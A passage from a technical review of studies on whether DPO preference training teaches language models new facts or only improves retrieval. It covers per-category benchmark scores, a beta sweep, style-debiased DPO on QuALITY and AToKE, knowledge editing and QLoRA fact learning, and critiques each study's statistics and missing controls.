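| Coding | 4.75 | 4.10 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 3.85 | 3.75 | 4.80 |
| Science | 4.95 | 5.30 | 4.65 | 4.85 | 5.30 | 5.05 | 4.65 |
| Extraction | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.90 | 4.75 | 4.35 | 4.95 | 4.80 |
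| Humanities | 4.10 | 3.95 | 3.70 | 3.95 | 3.40 | 4.30 | 3.75 |
| Writing | 3.80 | 2.90 | 4.55 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 3.70 | 3.30 |
| Role-play | 3.95 | 3.75 | 4.05 | 4.10 | 3.65 | 3.85 | 3.45 |
| Average | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.70 | 4.70 | 4.69 | 4.94 | 4.59 |

The DPO, KTO and ORPO models all averaged 4.70, but the judge gave the DPO model 2.90 for writing and the KTO model 4.55. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GRPO lowered the reasoning score by 0.75 points and the coding score by 0.30, but small gains in the other six categories kept the average at exactly 7.35.

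Many of these differences could be due to chance. Each model has 80 rated responses, or about ten per category. If ratings within a category have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the standard error of a category's score is about 0.8, nearly as large as the drop in the writing score after DPO. Role-play was the only category whose score moved in the same direction in all three models, falling by 0.20 to 0.40 points after DPO.

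Large failures do show up in the average score, even without a breakdown by category. ORPO cut Llama-3.2-3B's average from 6.33 to 2.12 and lowered its score in every category.

Sinha and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell chosen from rejected responses using the models' internal activations. On Llama and Qwen, the classifiers did worse after DPO than before, although both models' average MT-Bench scores had risen slightly. The training had therefore changed the models' internal representations in a way the average didn't reveal. A linear classifier can miss information that a model still holds in another form, so this result doesn't show that the models had become worse at judging answers.

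### A sweep of β with 14 probes

Pollanen (2026) argues in a January preprint, *The Viscosity of Logic*, that averages and preference margins can both lead developers to choose a worse model. Pollanen tested three older pretrained models, Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B, at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run started from a fresh copy of the model and lasted 200 steps with four pairs per step, so it used at most 800 pairs. Training updated only a small set of added weights.

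Pollanen used 14 short probes instead of a large benchmark. Three tested logic, three arithmetic, four formatting, two negated questions and two sycophancy, which here means the tendency to go along with a false claim, such as that the Earth is flat. The score for each probe was the answer margin, corrected for length, so a positive score means the model ranked the correct answer first. The table gives Mistral's average scores at some of the 13 values.

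| β | Logic | Arithmetic | Format | Sycophancy | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | +2.81 | +4.44 | +1.09 | +4.25 |
| 0.001 | −0.65 | +2.34 | −0.62 | −1.81 | +3.59 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 | +2.66 | −1.11 | −0.70 | +3.75 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 | +2.67 | −1.11 | +1.29 | +3.61 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | +2.71 | −1.00 | +1.55 | +3.83 |
| 0.010 | +0.04 | +2.75 | −0.90 | +1.25 | +3.66 |
| 0.012 | +0.15 | +2.72 | −1.09 | +0.87 | +3.67 |
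| 0.020 | −0.02 | +2.67 | −1.17 | +0.39 | +3.17 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | +2.47 | −1.24 | −0.09 | +2.02 |

The logic average is positive only at 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. Pollanen describes this narrow band as a region where the model's logic briefly improves, and compares the pattern to a phase transition, a sudden change like water freezing.

The scores on the individual logic probes don't support that description. At β = 0.01, Mistral scored −0.62 on one syllogism, +2.38 on another and −1.62 on a question about ordering. The average is slightly positive, but the model got only one of the three right. Across the sweep, it always got the second syllogism right and the ordering question wrong, and it got the first syllogism right only at β = 0.001. So it answered two probes correctly at β = 0.001, where the average was lowest, and one at every other setting, including those around β = 0.01, where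 the average became positive.

The format average has a similar problem. At β = 0.01, Mistral's four scores were +0.35, −0.04, −4.48 and +0.56. It got two right and nearly tied on a third, but one large error pulled the average down to −0.90.

The edges of the band are also doubtful because most of the sweep used a single seed. When Pollanen repeated the run at β = 0.006 with five seeds, Mistral's logic average had a standard deviation of about 0.13. A change of seed could easily produce the differences between the neighbouring averages of +0.16, −0.06, +0.04 and +0.15. The broader pattern is more credible, with logic averages near zero from β = 0.008 to 0.02 and around −0.4 or lower at both ends of the sweep. Sycophancy scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 0.88. The single run at β = 0.01 scored +1.25, but five runs at the same setting averaged −0.75.

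The other models had no such band. LLaMA's logic average was −0.95 at β = 0.01 and stayed negative throughout the sweep, while Qwen's scores changed gradually. The paper's tables don't include scores for any model before DPO, so readers can't tell whether training at any β improved or damaged a skill. The paper also doesn't name the preference data, so readers can't compare facts that were in the training data with facts that weren't.

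### The preference margin and LLaMA's logic score

For LLaMA, the correlation between preference margin and average logic score across the 13 values of β was −0.91, where −1 would mean that all the points lie on a falling straight line. A developer who chose the β with the largest margin would tend to get the model with the lowest logic score.

However, a correlation doesn't measure how much the logic score changed. Pollanen describes LLaMA's logic as "frozen" across the sweep, and the score stayed negative at three values of β when the learning rate varied by a factor of 20. The correlation may therefore describe small movements in answers that remained wrong. Both quantities also depend on β, and any two measures that change steadily with β will be strongly correlated.

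How to read the logged margin also depends on whether it is the preference margin or the reward margin, which is β times as large. The paper doesn't specify which, but the values suggest it is the reward margin. Mistral's logged margin was 1.4 at β = 0.0005 and 8.3 at β = 0.1. If these are preference margins, the model moved only a sixth as far at the smallest β as at the largest. That would be surprising, because the runs used a variant of Adam, which largely cancels the effect of β on step size.

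If the reported margins have already been multiplied by β, the underlying margins fall from 2,800 nats to 83 as β rises, which fits the usual pattern of smaller β values moving the model further. In Kruzhilov's sweep, which used plain gradient descent, the mean preference margin was also much smaller at β = 0.2 than at 0.002, but the reward margin, which is the preference margin multiplied by β, rose from 0.24 to 3. The main reason to doubt this reading is that 2,800 nats is a very large shift for 200 steps.

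Dividing Mistral's logged margins by β reverses all three of the correlations that Pollanen reports for that model:

| Mistral probes | Correlation with logged margin | After dividing the margin by β |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.27 | −0.61 |
| Format | −0.70 | +0.65 |
| Negation | −0.64 | +0.58 |

The paper's tables don't include LLaMA's margins at each β, so we can't tell whether the −0.91 would also change sign. The −0.91 is good evidence against choosing β by the logged margin, but much weaker evidence that a model loses logical ability as it learns preferences more strongly.

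### GSM8K scores and the order of training

Pollanen also reports that Mistral's GSM8K score peaked at β = 0.02 and describes the logic scores there as "strongly negative". But in the paper's table, the average logic score at that setting is −0.02, close to zero and the fourth-highest of the 13 values. The benchmark score peaked where the logic scores were near their best, so this result doesn't show that a rising benchmark score was hiding a decline in reasoning.

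At β = 0.002, the GSM8K score was zero. Pollanen calls the result degenerate and treats it as missing data. But training may have caused a real failure, since a small β made one model's output unusable in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Excluding the score could hide the kind of damage the study was looking for.

A separate experiment tested whether the order of training matters. One set of Mistral models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and another trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 more at β = 0.01. The figures below are averages over five seeds, and the $p$-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two procedures were equally good.

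| Skill | β = 0.01 only | β = 0.02, then 0.01 | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Sycophancy | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

The second procedure gave a lower average on all three skills. Pollanen concludes that training at a higher β causes damage that remains after β comes down, and compares this to metal that hardens when worked.

The statistical evidence is suggestive. For logic, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which makes fewer assumptions about the data, gave a $p$-value of 0.0625. This is the lowest value the test can give with five pairs of runs, because five differences all point in the same direction by chance once in 16 times. The test therefore couldn't have reached the usual 0.05 threshold, and its result doesn't contradict the 0.032. Neither of the two smaller $p$-values in the table would remain significant after a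 correction for testing three skills.

A more serious problem is that the second set of models trained for twice as many steps. Pollanen says this makes their lower scores more surprising, but longer training could have lowered the scores by itself. Running all 400 steps at β = 0.01 would separate the effect of longer training from that of β. Calling β = 0.02 the harsher setting is also questionable, because a larger β normally keeps the model closer to its reference model.

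*Capability Traps in DPO*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a very similar study and is probably a later version of the preprint. Its summary also reports that performance on logic fell sharply in one of three models as the preference score rose. But it reports that the order of training caused lasting damage to mathematics and formatting, whereas the preprint reported lasting damage to logic and formatting. If the two papers describe the same experiment, the finding of lasting damage to logic may not have held up.

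### What to publish alongside the average

Most of these uncertainties would disappear if researchers published the result for every question, before and after training. For MMLU, this is a file of 14,042 rows. Five kinds of information would be especially useful:

- the option the model chose on each question before and after DPO, and the probability of every option under a stated scoring rule;
- the number of gains and losses in each subject, along with the number of questions;
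- the same results for at least three seeds, which Pollanen also recommends near any peak in performance;
- the value of β, the preference margin without β, and the KL divergence from the reference model;
- whether the preference pairs contain the fact that each question asks for, or facts from which it follows.

The last item matters most for deciding whether DPO added knowledge. Suppose the preference pairs covered the facts behind 300 of the 1,000 questions in the opening example. The 60 gains and 58 losses might then divide like this:

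| Questions | Gains | Losses | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 on facts in the pairs | 45 | 10 | +11.7 points |
| 700 on other facts | 15 | 48 | −4.7 points |
| All 1,000 | 60 | 58 | +0.2 points |

The model would have improved on the facts it trained on and become worse at stating or selecting others.

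## Experiments that separate storing a fact from retrieving it

Yamamoto and Kawahara tried to separate storing facts from retrieving them by training a model in two stages. They used continued pretraining to store facts, then ran DPO on questions about the same facts, and tested the model after each stage. Standard DPO did not help on one benchmark and seriously hurt performance on the other, while a modified version raised accuracy on both. They conclude that the modified version improves retrieval, but their results would also fit if it had taught the model facts that continued pretraining had missed.

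### Questions about 265 stories

QuALITY is a set of four-option questions about long stories. Yamamoto and Kawahara asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct all 4,609 questions about 265 of the stories without showing it the text. It scored 41.24%, above the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because some wrong options are implausible even to someone who hasn't read the story. They then continued its pretraining on 449 million tokens of synthetic text, in which a language model described, in many different wordings, how the people and things in each story are related. This raised the score to 56.21%.

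For the preference pairs, GPT-5 mini wrote 26,291 new questions about the same stories, about 99 per story. Each question appeared once with options and once without. The chosen response gave brief reasoning and the correct answer, and the rejected response was the one the pretrained model had written.

| Training after continued pretraining | Best score | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.21% | 56.21% |
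| Standard DPO, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | 52.77% | 47.01% |
| Standard DPO, learning rate $5\times10^{-7}$ | 56.01% | 54.64% |
| Standard DPO, learning rate $2.5\times10^{-7}$ | 56.53% | 56.27% |
| IPO | 55.68% | 45.98% |
| KTO | 56.05% | 54.47% |
| SamPO | 57.32% | 57.32% |
| Modified DPO | 59.17% | 57.98% |

IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. SamPO counts the same number of tokens from both responses, which removes the effect of length. The learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which the original DPO paper used, did the most damage of the three.

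The reason is that about two thirds of the rejected responses were factually correct, as judged by GPT-5 mini against the source story. In one pair, the question is how a character called Charlie responds to the Chrysler Building in a ruined city. Both responses give option C, that he finds its grandeur hollow without living people. They differ mainly in wording and length (76 words in the chosen response, 116 in the rejected one). Training on this pair lowers the probability of a correct answer and teaches the model nothing about the story.

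DPO does teach the model to be brief. In the multiple-choice pairs, the rejected response was longer 98% of the time, averaging 135 words against 61 for the preferred one. After standard DPO at the middle learning rate, the model's answers shrank from 28 words to 15, even though it was prompted to reason first. At the highest learning rate, its answers also often broke the required format, and Yamamoto and Kawahara attribute some of the fall in accuracy to this.

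One obvious remedy is to discard the pairs whose rejected response is correct. This barely helped: the best of the filtered runs scored 56.79%.

### Reversing pairs whose rejected response is correct

The modified method, style-debiased DPO, keeps these pairs but swaps their labels, so that training favours the model's own correct response. It also weights their loss to cancel what the model would otherwise learn about style.

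Let $p$ be the share of pairs whose rejected response is wrong. Yamamoto and Kawahara assume that the preference margin is the sum of a factual part and a style part, and that the style part is the same for every pair. At the start of training, every pair pushes on its margin with equal strength. With $N$ pairs, the $Np$ ordinary ones push towards the chosen style, and the $N(1-p)$ swapped ones push away from it with weight $w$. The total push on style is proportional to

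$$Np-w\,N(1-p),$$

which is zero when $w=p/(1-p)$.

Suppose the rejected response is wrong in 300 of 900 pairs, so $w=0.5$. Standard DPO gives 900 units of push towards short answers. Discarding the 600 pairs with correct rejected responses still leaves 300 units, which may be why filtering did so little. Swapping those 600 pairs instead, at half weight, gives $300-0.5\times600=0$. The 300 ordinary pairs still push towards correct answers, and the swapped pairs have no factual difference to reverse, provided the judge labelled them correctly.

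That condition is substantial, because GPT-5 mini judged only 11% of the multiple-choice responses wrong without seeing the story, compared with 33% when it could check them against it. The cancellation is also exact only at the first step, and only if style differs in the same way in both groups. Rejected responses were at least similar in length, averaging 146 words when wrong and 134 when right.

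With the swap alone, early models could no longer stop writing, because every chosen response ended in the same way and most pairs now made that ending less likely. Yamamoto and Kawahara left the end-of-response token out of the loss and added a penalty that applies whenever a correct rejected response becomes less likely than it was in the reference model. Even so, average length rose to 200 words at the best checkpoint and 382 at the end of training, when 14% of responses ran past 1,000 words, mostly through repetition.

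The gain on QuALITY is less secure than it looks from the 59.17% score. Three runs with different seeds had best scores of 59.17%, 59.91% and 56.57%, an average of 58.55%. Each is the highest score the run reached on the test itself, which overstates the performance of any method whose accuracy rises and falls during training. At the end of training, the three runs averaged 56.83%, only 0.6 points above the model with no preference training.

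The evidence that the swap produced the gain is also mixed. Yamamoto and Kawahara report that the score fell from 59.17% to 55.82% without it, but the two runs had different learning rates. At the same learning rate, the version with the swap scored 56.61%, only 0.8 points higher than the version without it. They argue that a smaller dataset has much the same effect as a lower learning rate, so the first comparison isn't unreasonable, but neither comparison changes the swap alone.

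Longer answers may account for much of the improvement. One question was why a character named Baxter couldn't use his own bathroom. The pretrained model and the standard DPO model both answered immediately that it was out of order. The modified model first wrote a paragraph about Baxter's stateroom, a locked door and a precaution against his leaving the ship, then chose the correct option, that he was trying to sneak off. In the best run, the modified model reliably gave correct answers to 443 questions that the other two got wrong, and reliably missed 303 that the others got right. When it was wrong, it typically told a coherent but false version of the story, as confidently as when it was right.

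This looks like retrieval, since the model writes down what it recalls and then uses it to choose. If so, the benefit may come from reasoning before answering and have little to do with preferences. A simple test would be to make the pretrained model start every answer with a paragraph of recollection. If it also scored 59%, DPO would have taught it only the habit of recalling before it answers.

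### Facts that change over time

The results on AToKE, a test of facts with dates, are much clearer. For example, the footballer Brian Kidd played for Manchester United from 1967 to 1974 and for Arsenal from 1974 to 1976. The test covers both the old and the new fact, with and without the dates, so a model that only replaces Manchester United with Arsenal will fail half of it. After editing with ROME, a method that changes a model's weights directly, a model gave the right old fact for a stated period only 2.4% of the time, though this was an older model and the scoring was different.

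Yamamoto and Kawahara used 8,819 such cases. They wrote four sentences for each, paraphrased every sentence ten times and generated a question and answer from every version. They used both the sentences and the questions for continued pretraining, then reused the questions for the preference pairs. Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 8.6% of the test questions correctly.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E2B |
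|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected responses judged wrong | 14.8% | 13.2% | 73.4% |
| Accuracy after continued pretraining | 88.5% | 84.4% | 68.4% |
| After standard DPO | 73.8% | 48.5% | 67.3% |
| After modified DPO | 98.2% | 89.0% | 91.6% |

Standard DPO lowered accuracy in all three models, most in Qwen, where the fewest rejected responses were wrong. The modified version raised it in all three. Each run used only one seed, but a change of seed would not easily explain differences of 10 to 40 points. The long answers don't seem to have inflated the scores either. A response that contradicted the correct answer counted as wrong even if it also contained that answer, and most of the extra length was repetition.

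Yamamoto and Kawahara attribute standard DPO's failure to the large number of rejected responses that were correct. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma had few such responses and standard DPO still didn't help. Gemma's rejected responses averaged 14 words and its chosen ones 3, so the pressure to give shorter answers may have cancelled any benefit.

### Retrieval, or a second chance to learn

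Yamamoto and Kawahara conclude that the improvement must come from how the model retrieves what it has stored. Their argument is that most of the pretrained model's own responses were correct, so continued pretraining had stored a great deal. Standard and modified DPO then used the same correct answers as chosen responses, but only the modified version improved the model. If those answers were teaching the model new facts, standard DPO should have improved it too.

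The weakness in this reasoning is that standard DPO may have taught facts and done damage at the same time. Here are two possible accounts of Llama's scores on AToKE. The components are invented, but they add up to the real scores.

| | Retrieval only | Retrieval and new facts |
|---|---|---|
| After continued pretraining | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| Standard DPO: new facts | 0 | +8.0 |
| Standard DPO: damage | −14.7 | −22.7 |
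| Standard DPO: score | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| Modified DPO: new facts | 0 | +8.0 |
| Modified DPO: better retrieval | +9.7 | +1.7 |
| Modified DPO: score | 98.2% | 98.2% |

The published scores do not favour either column. The model had plenty of opportunity to learn from the preference data, because about 57,000 of the 387,287 pairs set a correct answer against a wrong one. The correct answers had already appeared in continued pretraining, so they were not new to the model as Orvania's capital would be. But a model that failed to store a fact during continued pretraining could still store it when it came up again in the preference data.

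Some details in the results suggest that this happened. The modified method helped Gemma most, by 23 points, and Gemma had apparently stored the least. A model with poor retrieval could improve that much without storing anything, but a model that was still learning facts would show the same pattern. (Gemma's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other, since it answered 68% of the test questions correctly while the judge rejected 73% of its responses to very similar training questions.)

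The Qwen results are more telling. On questions about the new fact with its dates, Qwen's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.0% after the modified training. It got 725 questions right that it had previously got wrong, and 1,001 wrong that it had previously got right. In 72% of those 1,001, it gave an answer that belonged to a different case, such as another player's club. It confused the old and new facts of the same case in only 5%. Yamamoto and Kawahara describe this as replacing a stored fact. If preference training can make a model link a player to the wrong club, it can presumably make it link a player to the right one too.

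The improvement also didn't spread to other facts. In the QuALITY experiment, MMLU went from 61.4% after continued pretraining to 61.2% after the modified DPO, and TruthfulQA fell from 44.4% to 41.8%. TruthfulQA also fell in all three AToKE models, whereas it usually rose after training on general preference data. So the training did not make the models better at retrieving knowledge in general. It may have improved retrieval of the trained material only, or taught the models more of it. But the usual MMLU scoring compares single answer letters, so it would miss any benefit from reasoning before answering.

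### The missing control

To settle the question, researchers would have to run the same preference training on facts the model had never stored. They could divide the AToKE cases into four groups and use invented people and clubs, so that the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining. The percentages below are invented, but the starting values are close to the real ones for Llama.

| In continued pretraining | In preference pairs | Before DPO | After, if DPO only improves retrieval | After, if the pairs also teach facts |
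|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Yes | No | 88% | 97% | 90% |
| No | Yes | 9% | 10% | 70% |
| No | No | 9% | 9% | 9% |

The published experiment covers only the top row, where both explanations predict the same result. The clearest test uses facts that appear only in the preference pairs, because the model has no earlier knowledge of them to retrieve. Testing these facts would also require reworded and reversed questions, as in the Orvania example.

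A useful control would be to train another copy on the chosen responses alone, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning. If that copy learned just as many facts, the learning would come from the chosen text, and the comparison with a rejected response would add little.

### Learning the news

*PASTA* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026), an earlier study, came close to this control. It used 128 Japanese entertainment news articles from May to July 2024, after the December 2023 cutoff of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before training, the model answered 2% of questions about them correctly. A larger model then wrote 200 paraphrases of every article and 50 questions with answers.

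Each round of training had three stages: continued pretraining on the paraphrases, supervised fine-tuning on the questions and answers, and standard DPO, with the correct answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. In the first round, the model's accuracy on 100 of the training questions rose from 2% to 14% after continued pretraining, 38% after fine-tuning and 67% after DPO. It scored 54% on new questions about the same articles. With ten times as many training questions, it reached 82% on new questions after two rounds.

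The DPO stage therefore added 29 points in the first round, but an example in the paper shows how it could do this without adding a fact. The model was asked for the three songs by the singer Fujii Kaze that led a chart in Thailand. After supervised fine-tuning, it named all three in the right order, then added that one of them had been number one for six weeks, which wasn't in the article. The judge marked the answer wrong. After DPO, the model named the three songs without the false claim, and the judge marked the answer right.

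Yamamoto and Kawahara also left out one stage at a time. Their results are averages over the first six rounds, with 100 new questions in each round.

| Stages in each round | Accuracy on fresh questions |
|---|---|
| All three | 64.0% |
| Continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | 35.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 22.7% |
| Continued pretraining and DPO | 20.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 13.7% |

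DPO helped a great deal when the model had already been trained on the articles and the answers. The closest comparison to the missing control left out continued pretraining, so the model saw the facts only in questions and answers. In that setting, adding DPO to supervised fine-tuning raised the average from 13.7% to 22.7%. That gap is larger than the sampling error on 600 questions, but each figure comes from a single training run, and the version with DPO had more training. The supervised stage had also shown the model the same answers first, so DPO may again have been refining answers the model had already partly learned.

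Applying DPO directly after continued pretraining didn't help on average. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 22.8% before DPO to 19.5% after it, which is consistent with the later failure of standard DPO on QuALITY and AToKE.

### Editing facts with preference pairs

The best evidence that preference training can write a fact into a model comes from research on knowledge editing, which means changing what a model says about one fact while leaving everything else alone. In *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization*, Rozner, Battash and colleagues (2024) used the new answer as the chosen response and the model's current answer as the rejected one. They repeated this for up to 500 facts in sequence and tested the model after the last edit.

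The adapted version of DPO generates the rejected response differently. Suppose we want to change a model's answer to where Lionel Messi was born from "Rosario, Argentina" to "Milan, Italy". Standard DPO lowers the probability of both words in the old answer, which may also weaken the model's knowledge that Rosario is in Argentina. In the adapted version, the model predicts each word of the rejected response from the preceding words of the new answer. Given "Milan", it already predicts "Italy", so that word is the same in both responses and cancels out of the loss, leaving only the change from "Rosario" to "Milan".

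The table gives results for LLaMA2-7B on counterfactual edits, in which the new "fact" is usually false. "Supervised" means ordinary fine-tuning of one layer on the new answer.

| | Standard DPO | Adapted DPO | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer given, 100 edits | 88.5% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| New answer given, 500 edits | 80.6% | 92.9% | 93.5% |
| Related questions right, 100 edits | 47.1% | 47.7% | 48.4% |
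| Related questions right, 500 edits | 39.9% | 46.3% | 44.4% |
| Unrelated facts unchanged, 100 edits | 50.4% | 52.9% | 24.5% |
| Unrelated facts unchanged, 500 edits | 28.0% | 47.9% | 18.1% |

False answers are useful here because the model is very unlikely to have stored them. In another dataset, one edit requires the model to answer "male" when asked which species the gene ZIC3 is specific to. The model learned to give this nonsensical answer, which it could hardly have retrieved from pretraining. The edited answers also carried over to rewordings of the question, which are part of the first measure. To some extent, they carried over to questions that used another name for the subject, reversed the relation or needed one more step.

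The success rates may be too high. Some of the outputs, such as "us Blue Jackbers" where the target is "Columbus Blue Bombers", look like predictions made one token at a time, with the correct earlier tokens supplied. A model scored this way gets credit for finishing an answer it might never start without help. This makes the exact percentages less reliable, but it would not by itself produce an answer like "male".

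Supervised fine-tuning on the new answer alone succeeded just as often, so the preference comparison doesn't seem to be what stores the fact. The adapted version does less damage to other facts.

These results also come from training that was very different from an ordinary DPO run. Rozner and colleagues trained on one fact at a time until the model gave the new answer, which took 29 steps on average. They also made a new reference copy before every edit, so the loss never kept the model close to its original state. An ordinary run uses one fixed reference and makes only a few passes over the data, so a fact that appears in only one of 60,000 pairs gets far less training.

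The study also gives an example of new facts that do not show up in a benchmark average. After 100 edits with standard DPO, LLaMA2-7B gave the new answer 86.4% of the time on the dataset that included ZIC3, while its MMLU score rose from 41.24% to 41.55%.

DPO is also used to make a model more accurate in general. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) takes this approach and identifies the main difficulty as building preference pairs that reward factual accuracy. Pairs that the model writes itself can rarely teach it a new fact, but a chosen response from a reference work can contain facts that the model has never stored, as in knowledge editing.

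Adding unfamiliar facts through the chosen responses could make a model hallucinate more. Yamamoto and Kawahara cite work by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) as evidence that learning new knowledge increases hallucination, and note that models learn new facts more slowly than facts they already know.

### What supervised training on new facts looks like

Supervised training gives a baseline for how well a model can learn facts it has never seen. In *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 1,938 questions and answers about 14 small cities from OpenStreetMap, a public map database. The facts included which city a place is in and which road is nearest to it. They replaced all the names with codes, so the model couldn't rely on what it had read about the real places.

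Before training, they compared each correct answer with five wrong answers of the same type. The model gave the correct answer a higher probability per token in 58% of these comparisons, with an average lead of 0.26 nats, yet it produced the correct answer for only 2.4% of the questions. The model can't have stored facts about places with made-up codes, so the small lead must come from regularities in the data, such as some answers being more common than others. A positive average lead over randomly chosen wrong answers is therefore poor evidence that a model has stored a fact.

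After training, the researchers tested the model on 900 rewordings of the questions. QLoRA, the method in the title, trains a small set of added weights on a compressed copy of the model. QLoRA's rank determines the number of added weights. The table shows the checkpoints that came closest to 95% accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy on reworded questions | Share of general benchmark score kept |
|---|---|---|
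| All weights | 76.1% | 96.9% |
| QLoRA, rank 8 | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 93.3% | 89.9% |
| QLoRA, rank 32 | 94.6% | 73.3% |
| QLoRA, rank 64 | 90.4% | 38.8% |

Before training, accuracy on these rewordings was 9.9%, about the same as guessing. The model could learn most of the facts while losing only 2% to 3% of its general score, but learning nearly all of them lowered that score much more.

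This weakens another argument for the retrieval account. Yamamoto and Kawahara note that their modified DPO hardly affected general benchmarks, which they regard as consistent with stored knowledge staying much the same. On AToKE, Llama's average over six benchmarks fell about 2% during the preference stage, from 0.610 to 0.597. The rank 8 model in Zheng and colleagues' study lost a similar share while learning more than two thirds of its new facts. The tests and models differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but a small loss on general benchmarks doesn't rule out a large gain in stored facts.

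The map data would also suit the missing control, because the model would have no stored answers to retrieve. A tester could turn the same questions into preference pairs, with a wrong code as the rejected response, and compare the DPO results with the supervised ones.

### Evidence from inside the network

All these experiments infer what a model has stored from its answers. Examining the weights and internal activations should in principle be more direct, but so far researchers have learned more from this about where alignment affects a model than about where facts are stored.

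Chen and colleagues retrained only the final layer of Llama 2 to imitate the aligned model. They found that the pretrained and aligned models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens of a response, and the new final layer removed almost all of this early difference. Many of the changes were openings such as "To find", which lead the model into a worked answer. The difference was smaller later in the response, but the new final layer removed a smaller share of it.

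How much of the gain from alignment the new layer recovered depended on the test and the size of the model. On TruthfulQA, it recovered nearly the whole gain for the 7-billion-parameter model but only two thirds for the 13-billion-parameter one, whose share of true and informative answers rose from 23% to 55%, against 71% for the fully aligned model. On GSM8K, it recovered 53% of the gain for the smaller model and 62% for the larger one, whose score rose from 6.6% to 22.6%, against 32.4% for the fully aligned model. So a sizeable part of what alignment changed lay deeper in the network, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this part concerns reasoning and the use of context. It could include facts, but their tests can't separate facts from reasoning. Meta also aligned these models with RLHF, so the results apply to DPO only by analogy.

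Scoring a multiple-choice test by answer letter uses a single token at the start of the answer. Alignment changes the probabilities most at that position, and the change there is the most superficial. A shift in the letter score after preference tuning is therefore weak evidence about facts stored deeper in the network.

Safety behaviour was easier to transfer than mathematical skill. Further fine-tuning on a few examples can remove a model's safety training, but Chen and colleagues restored 88% of it by reattaching their final layer, without lowering MMLU accuracy. This suggests that a large change in behaviour can leave most stored facts unchanged.

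In their comparison of six alignment methods, Sinha and colleagues used linear classifiers to detect the quality of a response, rather than particular facts, directly from model activations. The classifiers performed worse after DPO, but this doesn't show whether the models gained or lost any facts.

A more useful probe is the classifier that Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues built in *Inside-Out* to find hidden knowledge. After continued pretraining, Llama still got about 4,000 of the 35,276 AToKE questions wrong. Before running DPO, a tester could train the classifier on other questions and apply it to these. If it ranked the correct club above the wrong ones for most of the questions that DPO later fixed, the model had already stored those facts and needed help stating them. If it did no better than chance, new learning would be the more likely explanation, though the model might still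 hold the facts in a form the classifier can't detect.
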